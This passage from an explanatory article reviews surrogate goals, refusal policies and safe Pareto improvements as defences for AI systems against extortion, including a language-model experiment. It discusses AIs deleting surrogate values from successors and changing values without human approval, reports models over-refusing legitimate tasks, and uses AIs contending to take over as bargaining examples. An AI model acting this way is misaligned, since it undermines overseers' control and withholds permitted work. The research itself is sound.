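- a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener some amount to carry out
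- an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much.

The agenda calls a policy simply "concession-equivalent" when α is very slightly above 1.

Suppose the target in the example gives in 60% of the time. A threat against its original goal costs the threatener 5 to carry out, so it earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If α is 1.25, a surrogate threat that costs only 4 has the same 60% chance of success and earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, so the threatener switches to the surrogate. The target still pays 10 as often as before, but the other 40% of threats no longer harm its original goal.

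The discount makes threats slightly more attractive. The threatener now breaks even if the target gives in 29% of the time, instead of 33%, so some threateners that would have stayed silent will make threats. With α at 1.02, the break-even rate falls only to 32.9%. DiGiovanni calls the arrangement an approximate SPI because carried-out threats become less bad for both sides and the threatener has at most a tiny incentive to demand more.

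The discount has to be much larger if the threatener doubts that the surrogate goal is real. The table assumes that a target with a fake surrogate goal would always refuse surrogate threats.

| Threatener's estimate of the chance that the goal is fake | Expected chance of payment | Most the surrogate threat can cost if it is to match the real one | Break-even chance of payment at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
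| 0% | 60% | 5.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 54% | 3.0 | 23% |
| 20% | 48% | 1.5 | 13% |
| 33% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

At 33%, carrying out the surrogate threat must leave the threatener no worse off, and rivals that believe in the goal could then threaten it without risk. A designer can't make up for serious doubt about the goal just by making the surrogate threat easier to carry out.

Another way to attract threats to the surrogate is to make the AI a little less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but warn that some threateners may ignore the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence. The AI would then refuse more of their threats, and the original goal would suffer.

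### Making the goal believable

A threatener acts on its beliefs about the target's values, and those beliefs may be wrong. If Alice adopts the surrogate goal but Bob thinks she is pretending, he threatens her life as before. She still cares about her life and responds as she would have without the surrogate goal, so she is no worse off. If she only pretends to adopt the goal and Bob believes her, he threatens to make a sphere, and she can ignore the threat. Successful pretence would therefore be even better for her than adopting the goal, which gives Bob a good reason to be suspicious.

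It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an agent has a surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that people infer an agent's values largely from what it does. Someone who keeps avoiding danger, for example, evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal should have almost no effect on the agent's everyday behaviour, so an observer sees plenty of evidence for the original goal and hardly any for the surrogate. The agent could spend some resources on preventing spheres to show that it minds them, though this defeats part of the purpose of a surrogate goal.

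Alice also has less reason to advertise the change once she has made it. By then she hates the sphere, and telling people about it invites them to threaten it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. For AI, he hopes that developers can build systems whose goals anyone can inspect. DiGiovanni lists as an open question whether a developer could give an AI a surrogate goal and let it handle the whole negotiation, so that rivals might only have to verify the goal, without working out how the AI would have bargained without it.

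### Whether the AI would keep the goal

Yudkowsky raised a different problem in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He imagines an AI that contains an exact description of human values, *V*. An extorter could use *V* to find the worst possible threat, and a cosmic ray that reversed the sign of *V* could make the AI produce the worst possible world. An apparent solution is to add a term, *W*, that treats one meaningless event, such as a piece of paper carrying a particular long code, as the worst thing that could happen. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with harmless paper, and an extorter would threaten to print the code.

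Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't work because the AI would see that no one would have a reason to print the code if its values didn't mention it. It would then have a reason to leave *W* out of any successor it built. Baumann adds that the AI might do as its designers did and adopt a second surrogate goal, this time to deflect threats to create the sphere.

Where extortion is the only concern, the AI has less reason to delete the surrogate goal than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. If the surrogate closely matches the original goal, deleting it redirects threats to the original goal, which the AI minds just as much. The AI would still be tempted to add another surrogate, since it would regard the new one as harmless. Repeated replacements need not hurt the designers, who place no value on any of the surrogates. But a threatener that saw the AI keep changing its values would have less reason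 to believe that it held the latest ones.

Yudkowsky considered another repair, in which *W* concerns an event that would happen at least once anyway and that nobody otherwise cares about. Deleting *W* would not stop the event. The designers would then have to set the weight of *W* so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event. This conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that almost never happens by itself. Yudkowsky preferred that an early AI not contain a full description of human values, so that the description could not be used, by accident or by an extorter, to find the worst outcome.

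Baumann replies that the agent can commit to keeping its new values, for example by valuing their preservation for its own sake. He admits that it isn't clear how to implement this. Ruling out any change of values could be a mistake if the agent later discovered other good reasons to change. A strict ban could also come too early, before the agent has adopted a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so he suggests an exception for that case.

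An updateless agent might avoid the problem. Baumann points out that such an agent can keep its original values and adopt a policy of treating threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to its life. It then has no added goal that it might want to delete. Concession equivalence fits this approach well because its definition refers only to how the target responds, not to what the target wants.

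The agent would sometimes have to pay 10 to prevent a sphere it doesn't mind. Like Parfit's threat-ignorer, it would have to keep to its policy even at a loss, because a rival that expected it to reconsider would threaten its life instead.

### Private information about the threatener's costs

A believable and stable surrogate goal can still fail because the designer doesn't know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. The threatener may know, for instance, that its allies would forgive an attack on the original goal, so it would lose less from that attack than the designer assumed. The designer could allow for such surprises by ensuring that the threatener would lose much less by attacking the surrogate goal, but this would also strengthen the threatener's bargaining position.

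Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, put this trade-off into a model. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these numbers. It chooses the surrogate if θ_S > θ_O. If *p* is the chance that the threat ends up being carried out and *T* is the harm it would do, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

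*p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O).

Baumann assumes that the two sides bargain over the payment and reach the Nash solution. Under this solution, every unit the threatener saves on carrying out a fully credible threat raises the payment by half a unit. The average bargaining loss is therefore half the expected value of θ_S − θ_O, counting any negative difference as zero.

In his example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of θ_S is higher than that of the other payoff by μ, the designer's discount. The last two columns of the table show the results of his formulas for a harm of 100.

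| Discount (μ) | Chance that the threat moves to the surrogate | Average bargaining loss | Net benefit if 10% of threats end in harm | Net benefit if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 4.7 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 7.0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 8.2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 8.3 | −0.52 |

With no discount, the surrogate attracts only half of the threats. If one threat in ten ends in harm, a discount of 2 or 3 units is well worth having. If only one in a hundred does, a small discount or none is better, though many threats will still target the original goal. If one in a thousand does, the surrogate can save at most 0.1 units on average, which is less than the bargaining loss in any row. A much larger harm would make the surrogate worthwhile even at that rate, so the case for a surrogate goal is strongest for catastrophic threats.

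The threatener can be uncertain too. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener that knows roughly how much pressure a threat to the original goal would create but has to guess about the surrogate. In one version, the threatener does very badly if the target is hardly vulnerable and gains little extra if it is highly vulnerable. To attract the threat in that version, the surrogate must on average be 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original goal if the threatener's estimate of the surrogate is typically off by a factor of 2.7, and about 55 times as vulnerable if the estimate is typically off by a factor of 7.4.

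A less cautious threatener would need less persuading to target the surrogate, and one that liked to gamble might even prefer it for its uncertainty. Baumann doesn't know whether real situations produce such severe trade-offs. The model still gives designers another reason to choose a surrogate that closely resembles the original threat, since the threatener can then estimate the surrogate's effect more easily.

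### Bargaining harder because conflict is harmless

If a designer had the AI refuse every surrogate threat because such threats are harmless, the threatener would gain nothing from them and would go back to threatening the original goal.

Kovařík regards this as the main weakness of surrogate goals. In his example, a caravan travels through a forest where bandits may demand some of its goods. The bandits can come armed, or the two sides can agree that the bandits will come unarmed and the caravan will respond as if they were armed.

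| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan gives in as before, the agreement earns each side 1 more. But the merchant who sends the caravan knows about the agreement and can now order it to resist, which earns him 9 instead of 4, while the bandits lose 1. If the bandits foresee this order, they will refuse the agreement and keep their weapons, and the caravan will give in to them.

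The merchant may not have to change his plans deliberately. If many merchants send out caravans, those whose caravans happen to resist more will earn more, and others may copy them. AI developers could drift towards tougher bargaining in the same way, by keeping the systems that earn the most.

The change can also harm people who aren't extorting anyone. If the bandits can earn 1 as farmers, they give up banditry, which is good for everyone else. But Kovařík describes another version with rangers, who keep the forest free of monsters, in place of the bandits. If the rangers leave because caravans no longer pay them, the merchant gives up the route. He gets 0 and the rangers get 1, although both could have had 3.

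One reader replied that, besides treating unarmed bandits like armed ones, the caravan could commit to resisting only as often as it would if all bandits carried weapons. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but didn't see how a merchant could make such a commitment. A world without the agreement might be so different that nobody could say what the merchant would have done in it. He thought the commitment was more realistic for very powerful AI systems.

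Oesterheld accepts that bargaining behaviour must stay the same but thinks this is possible in some settings. Suppose two people send lawyers to negotiate, and each contracts to pay their lawyer as though the harmless substitutes were real harms. The lawyers then have a reason to take surrogate threats seriously, even if a client begs them never to give in. A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, though Oesterheld doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is. He also concedes that his scheme could go wrong over a longer period. If he planned to hand his resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years, expecting its protection might change how he trains his AI systems until then.

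DiGiovanni's agenda distinguishes two conditions that would keep demands where they would have been:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to bargain exactly as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the scheme. For a surrogate goal, taking part means threatening the surrogate.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to bargain as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

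An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose an AI would normally give in to 60% of threats. Its developers expect any harm to fall on the surrogate goal, so they train it to give in to only 20%, whatever the target of the threat. The AI satisfies participation independence because it treats every threatener alike. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because the developers would have chosen 60% if they had known that a threatener would ignore the surrogate. If such a threatener has already committed to attacking the original goal, the target's average loss rises from 46 units to 82.

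Participation independence gives the threatener a reason to take part, since it faces the same bargaining behaviour whether or not it does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses the related fear that accepting a less harmful fallback weakens an agent's position. It models agents that commit through computer programs, and its results assume that rivals won't punish a program for being open to such a fallback if it otherwise treats them no differently. DiGiovanni is less sure that this holds if rivals react to crude facts about an agent, such as whether it uses these schemes at all.

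The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled, but foreknowledge independence protects the target from threateners that never switch. It also makes timing important, because an AI that adopts its surrogate goal before making any other commitments will decide how hard to bargain while it really minds surrogate threats. Its developers could instead fix its bargaining policy before it adopts the goal, knowing that surrogate threats can't hurt them.

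### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. In April 2026 they reported results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since replaced. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, training it further on examples in April 2024.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory, and the model being tested has to advise him whether to give in. In the version with the real threat, the company will spend money on spreading rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the version with the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

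The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. Such a model already treats both kinds of threat alike, so testing it can't show whether a surrogate goal works. In other trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. In the final prompt, the researchers told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The results therefore describe models steered towards varied responses.

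They compared four methods:

1. A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the corresponding real ones.
3. A three-step method asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into the corresponding real one, and then asks for a response to the translation.
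4. A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Each step of the three-step method runs in a separate conversation. The model that gives the final response is shown only the real threat and isn't told that the original one was harmless. This removes the temptation that worries Kovařík, but only for that decision. The developers still know that the original threat was harmless, and they could change how the model responds to real threats.

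For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated how often the model gave in. They then averaged the squared differences between its response to the surrogate threat under each method and its ordinary response to the real one. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to see whether the model would start protecting banknotes unnecessarily.

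| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Typical change when no threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answer only | Much worse than the others | Over 10% |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The ranking in the middle column was the same for every model. On this measure, a score of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged. The estimates of that change, which correct for random variation between samples, were slightly below zero. The simple prompt did poorly on this test too. The three-step method failed on GPT-3.5 because the model refused to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios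 produced usable answers.

Even a gap of three percentage points can matter to a threatener. If the target gives in to 60% of real threats but only 57% of surrogate ones, a surrogate threat that costs 5 to carry out earns 3.55 on average instead of 4. To earn 4, it would have to cost no more than about 3.95. A designer could use measurements like these to set the discount, as long as the threatener sees the same figures.

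The simple prompt sometimes affected unrelated abilities. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, apparently mostly because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on test scores. This is to be expected for the three-step method, which passes a question to the model unchanged if it contains no surrogate threat.

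The method still relies on the model to recognise surrogate threats, but rivals have less reason to exploit this than with Kokotajlo's classifier. A threatener that wants to use the surrogate has reason to state the threat plainly, because the AI would dismiss a hidden one as pointless.

The experiment included no threatener to choose between the two threats, inspect the model or decide whether to believe its goal was real. The choice was also unusually simple, since the model could only give in or not. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A similar difficulty arises if the real threat would draw in a third party and the surrogate threat would not.

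Newer models might follow the simple prompt more faithfully, but they might also be quicker to notice that a surrogate threat does no harm. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. The latest related work, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), is mathematical and measures how often safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) exist in randomly generated games. DiGiovanni plans to examine how language models handle these ideas in chats and then in negotiations between agents. He reports that the models available in early 2026 mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even when given a good deal of background material.

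## Choosing between refusal and a surrogate goal, or using both

Refusal is useful if it stops rivals from making threats, while a surrogate goal is useful once a rival carries out a threat.

| | Refusal policy | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Resources lost to demands | None | As much as before |
| Harm to the original goal from a carried-out threat | All of it | None if the rival targeted the surrogate, otherwise all of it |
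| Effect on the threatener | Hostile, because it loses its expected gain | Neutral, if the designer matches the two threats well |
| What rivals have to verify | That the AI will still refuse once a threat has arrived | That the AI minds the surrogate outcome as much as the real harm |
| Change to the AI's values | None, if its decision theory or some outside commitment makes it refuse | An added goal, or a policy of acting as if it had one |

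Refusal also requires the AI to tell threats from ordinary offers. A surrogate goal that is always active does not.

### Comparing the losses

Suppose that in the 10/100/5 example an AI with no defence gives in to 60% of threats. It loses 10 when it gives in and 100 when it refuses, so each threat costs it an average of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46.

A surrogate goal that attracts every threat removes the second term and leaves a loss of 6. If it attracts only 90% of threats, the rest add 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, bringing the loss to 10. Baumann warns that a threatener may know something about its own costs that makes the original goal the better target, so the second figure is more realistic.

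An AI that always refuses loses 100 to each threat that refusal fails to deter. It therefore does better than an AI with a perfect surrogate goal only if refusal cuts threats to below 6% of their former number. The threshold is 10% if the surrogate goal attracts 90% of threats, and 46% if the other AI has no defence.

For other cases, let *y* be the chance that the AI gives in without a refusal policy, *d* the share of threats that the surrogate attracts, *D* the demand and *H* the harm. Refusal is better if the share of threats that remain is below

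*y*(*D*/*H*) + (1 − *y*)(1 − *d*).

| Case (the AI gives in to 60% of threats unless it has a refusal policy) | Loss per threat with the surrogate goal | Refusal is better if this share of threats or less remains |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate attracts every threat | 6 | 6% |
| Surrogate attracts 90% | 10 | 10% |
| Surrogate attracts 50% | 26 | 26% |
| Attracts 90%, and its discount brings a fifth more threats | 12 | 12% |
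| Attracts 90%, and each payment leads to 0.9 further demands | 22 | 22% |
| Attracts 90%, harm of only 20 | 6.8 | 34% |
| Attracts every threat, harm of 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Attracts 90%, harm of 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% |
| Attracts 90%, harm of 1,000,000 | 40,006 | 4.0% |

Refusal looks best when the harm is small, when payments invite further demands, or when rivals mostly ignore the surrogate. A reliable surrogate looks best when the harm is extreme. But if the surrogate fails to divert one threat in ten, the limit never falls below 4%, however large the harm, because those threats reach the original goal and the AI refuses 40% of them. When the harm is extreme, the demands hardly matter, and the better defence is the one under which fewer threats against the original goal are carried out.

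The AI's readiness to give in matters less than one might expect, because the limit is a weighted average of *D*/*H* and the share of threats that the surrogate misses. If both are 10%, the limit is 10% however often the AI gives in.

These limits are hard to meet, judging by the kidnapping data. Brandt and colleagues attributed a 64% to 87% increase in kidnappings to concessions, and undoing that increase would leave 53% to 61% of the kidnappings. An AI whose refusal reduced threats by no more than that would lose more than an AI with no defence. But a rival that can inspect an AI might respond much more strongly to its refusal than kidnappers did.

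### Whether refusal invites punishment

The calculation leaves out the punishment that refusal may provoke. Baumann expects threateners to aim it at the original goal, because they want to influence an agent that is still deciding whether to adopt the policy and so far cares only about that goal.

Even a little punishment by rivals could make refusal worse than a perfect surrogate goal. If 4% of threats remain under refusal, the AI loses an average of 4 units for every threat it would otherwise have received, compared with 6 with a perfect surrogate. If rivals also punish the AI three times for every hundred such threats, and it loses 100 units each time, its average loss under refusal rises to 7.

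The obvious reply is that a promise to punish refusers is itself a threat, since carrying it out would leave the punisher worse off and its purpose is to make others give in. An AI that drops its refusal policy out of fear of punishment has yielded before anyone has made a demand, and has shown rivals an easy way to defeat the policy. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld similarly says that an agent needs some resistance to other people's commitments, or anyone could control it by announcing one.

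Punishing refusers also creates a free-rider problem among extorters. In the example, each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 5, while every extorter benefits from having fewer refusers. Small extorters would do better to leave the punishing to someone else. A single dominant extorter would have more reason to punish, since it would collect most of the later payments.

This reply doesn't remove the danger because, like refusal in general, it does nothing about rivals that have already committed themselves. Baumann still concedes that a commitment never to give in might be valuable.

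Oesterheld draws a different conclusion from the need to resist commitments. If everyone ignores everyone else's commitments, racing to commit first doesn't decide the outcome, so he would rather look for a measure that no rival has reason to resist. Oesterheld and colleagues see a surrogate goal as having this advantage over a commitment to refuse. In the example, a threatener expects to gain 4 per threat whether the AI has a well-matched surrogate goal or no defence, but at most 0 if the AI always refuses.

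A rival deciding whether to retaliate will go by its own view of what it has lost, even if one could argue that an extorter has no claim to that 4 and that refusal leaves it no worse off than if it had never met its target.

With a surrogate goal, the designer also doesn't have to judge whether a demand is reasonable. In Oesterheld's example, someone threatens to report his online bank account unless his AI pays $20. If he once promised this person $20, it isn't clear that the AI should refuse. He could offer $5, but the other person might hold out for $18, and they would be bargaining again. Instead, he opens a dummy account he has no use for and has the AI care about it as much as the real one. He can do this without knowing who is right about the $20 or whether the AI will pay.

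### Safe Pareto improvements in general

The same idea works in disputes where neither side is an extorter. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send the army to demand the desert, or give it up and use the army only to defend the country's own territory. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will do.

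The parliaments can still protect themselves. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, provided the other parliament does the same. A commission can now demand the desert only by sending its country's leader there, and it must treat a meeting of the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choice as before under different names, so they should decide the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, the two leaders now meet in the desert and nobody gets hurt.

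This assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Such an improvement is called "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting how the bargaining will go, including who gets the desert. Paying a rival $10 to call off a dispute would be unsafe in this sense, because nobody knows whether the dispute would have cost more than that.

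A later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), applies this reasoning to anyone who must choose which game others will play. In one example, Alice and Bob could play either of two versions of chicken. The versions have the same structure, but each payoff in the second is double the matching payoff in the first, plus four. If Alice and Bob would behave the same way in both, each is better off in the second, even if nobody can say who will swerve.

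Both countries have to change their instructions, whereas a surrogate goal requires only the target to change. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the second kind of improvement unilateral. Refusal is also unilateral, but it isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because the threatener ends up with less.

### The gap in the justification

A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than some default. In the desert example, the default is for each parliament to tell its commission to do its best in the original game. Oesterheld later pointed out, as DiGiovanni describes, that the players may have other options besides the default and its improved version, and nothing shows that the improvement is better than those.

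If the default is to let the AI respond to threats as it sees fit, a well-made surrogate goal reduces the loss from 46 to 6, and it would help at any other rate of giving in below 100%. But the designer could also order the AI to refuse every threat. Whether that is better depends on how many threats would still be made, and safe Pareto improvements were supposed to make that kind of forecast unnecessary.

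One way to close the gap is to find an improvement that works whatever strategy an agent starts with, including refusal. The designer could then add the improvement to refusal instead of choosing between them. DiGiovanni and two colleagues tried this with the renegotiation programs described below. Another way is for the agent to adopt a surrogate goal first and only then consider what else to commit to.

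### Adding a surrogate goal to a refusal policy

A surrogate goal could make a refusal policy much less dangerous. In the invented figures used earlier, a refuser still receives 40 threats for every 1,000 it would otherwise receive.

The surrogate could attract the 5 threats that come from wrong predictions and the 20 that come from doubts about the policy, because those rivals hope for payment and can choose what to threaten. But a rival that doubts the refusal policy may doubt the surrogate goal too. The surrogate probably wouldn't attract the other 15 threats, because a rival that bound itself early may have picked its target before the surrogate existed, and a spiteful rival wants to do real harm.

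| Defence | Average loss, harm of 100 | Average loss, harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (gives in to 60% of threats) | 46 | 406 |
| Surrogate goal that attracts 90% of threats | 10 | 46 |
| Refusal | 4 | 40 |
| Both, if rivals believe in the surrogate | 1.5 | 15 |
| Both, if the rivals that doubt the refusal also doubt the surrogate | 3.5 | 35 |

The losses are averages for each threat that the undefended AI would have received. On these figures the combination is always better than either defence alone, but much better than refusal only if rivals find the surrogate more credible than the refusal. Better inspection would reduce this advantage, because it would deter the same 25 threats that the surrogate attracts.

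In a milder combination, the AI refuses only threats against the original goal. Oesterheld does this in his bank account example, where he tells the AI never to give in to threats against the real account. If every rival switches to the dummy account, the AI loses 6 per threat, and the rivals do as well as before.

If a share *i* of rivals ignore the surrogate and punish refusal, the AI loses 6 + 94*i* per threat. With an ordinary surrogate that attracts 90% of threats, it loses 10 per threat, so selective refusal is better only if it reduces the share of rivals that threaten the original goal from 10% to about 4% or less.

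### Why the surrogate goal should come first

Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before even considering measures hostile to threateners, such as refusal. Any punishment for those measures would then fall on the surrogate. This works only if the punishers want to influence someone who minds the surrogate outcome, such as an AI that makes its own commitments. If human developers decide on the refusal policy, harming the surrogate won't deter them, so a punisher still has a reason to attack what they care about.

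DiGiovanni favours this order because whoever sets the policy should care about surrogate threats. Developers who expect a perfect surrogate to protect them would choose to refuse even if refusing deterred nobody.

A rival that sees the developers commit to refusal first may suspect this, ignore the surrogate and threaten the original goal. The surrogate would then fail when the refusal policy made it most necessary.

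A hasty refusal policy could also prevent the AI from using a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni worries about crude early commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. For example, an AI with an irrevocable rule to treat all threats as empty could never take surrogate threats seriously, so rivals would have no reason to make them.

Developers whose AI already refuses threats may still be able to show that the surrogate goal isn't why it refuses. Oesterheld suggests, for bargaining in general, using the same AI in dealings where a surrogate goal isn't possible, perhaps because nobody could verify it. If the AI refuses just as often there, a rival can see that the surrogate goal hasn't made it tougher. This evidence is harder to produce if the developers can choose a new AI for each dealing. If ten were available, they could choose an especially stubborn one whenever they had a surrogate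 goal in place.

Putting the surrogate goal in place first takes time, which a rival might use to commit to a threat. A designer might save time by not working out a surrogate for every possible dispute in advance. Oesterheld imagines a general instruction to look for a safe Pareto improvement at the start of any strategic interaction and adopt one if it exists. The AI would then have to design a good surrogate itself and make it credible before the rival acted. Designing it would include estimating the rival's losses from each threat.

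### Renegotiation when two commitments clash

A surrogate goal may come too late for a rival that has already committed to harming the original goal. Renegotiation programs are meant for clashes between committed agents, provided that both prepare for one. In the simplest version, each agent submits a program that does the following:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
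2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies.
3. If they would clash, it proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise the clash goes ahead.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with the two AIs mentioned earlier, which demand 50% and 80% of a successor's values. Because these demands add up to more than 100%, one of the AIs would end up setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, the AIs make the same demands, but both programs then propose that each AI try to take over without using doomsday devices. If each has an even chance of winning, both can expect far more than they would have got if the device had gone off. Neither AI has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair share.

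The AIs could make the replacement even less violent by simulating the war and honouring the result, or by holding a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

In the 10/100/5 example, a target committed to refusing and a threatener committed to carrying out its threat would end up with −100 and −5. Their programs could agree that the threatener will burn 5 units of its own money instead, which leaves the target at 0 and the threatener no worse off. If they agreed to cancel the threat and burn nothing, the threatener would lose nothing by threatening a refuser and would have a reason to make many more threats. The replacement should therefore be almost as bad for the threatener as carrying out the original threat.

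### When each side would accept renegotiation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives conditions under which being open to renegotiation never makes a player worse off in expectation. The players submit their programs simultaneously, and the programs can read each other exactly. Each player is also certain that if the two programs fail to agree on a replacement, the other player will treat its program as it would have treated the original strategy. If the players also prefer to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent, they will all do so.

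They still have to propose the same replacement, which could restart the dispute. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might now propose its own favourite slot as the replacement.

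To solve this, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the two choose from the overlap. A deal is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. A program can safely add outcomes that give the other side no more than its worst efficient deal would, which in the scheduling case is 1. The other side could have had that much just by conceding, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. If both programs add such outcomes, each principal is guaranteed at least 1.

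This guarantee also assumes that the other side won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing better ones. The players need a common rule for choosing within the overlap too. But they have no reason to fight over the rule, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

In the extortion example, the efficient outcomes are that nobody makes a threat or that the target pays. A clash that would have left the target with −100 and the threatener with −5 now leaves them with at least −10 and 0 on average. Oesterheld similarly argues that a target gains a great deal even from the worst available replacement for a catastrophe, whereas a founder who accepts the smallest share that makes joining a start-up worthwhile gains almost nothing.

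The guarantee is less attractive once the threatener anticipates it. If the threatener loses nothing in a clash, any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, whereas without the guarantee a threat needed a one-in-three chance. DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the published program, which offers its fallback to any rival using the same type of program, however aggressively that rival renegotiates. He thinks attaching conditions to the offer would probably solve this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally. He also wants to know whether the results still hold if one side commits first, as a threatener often would, or if the two sides can't verify exactly how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.
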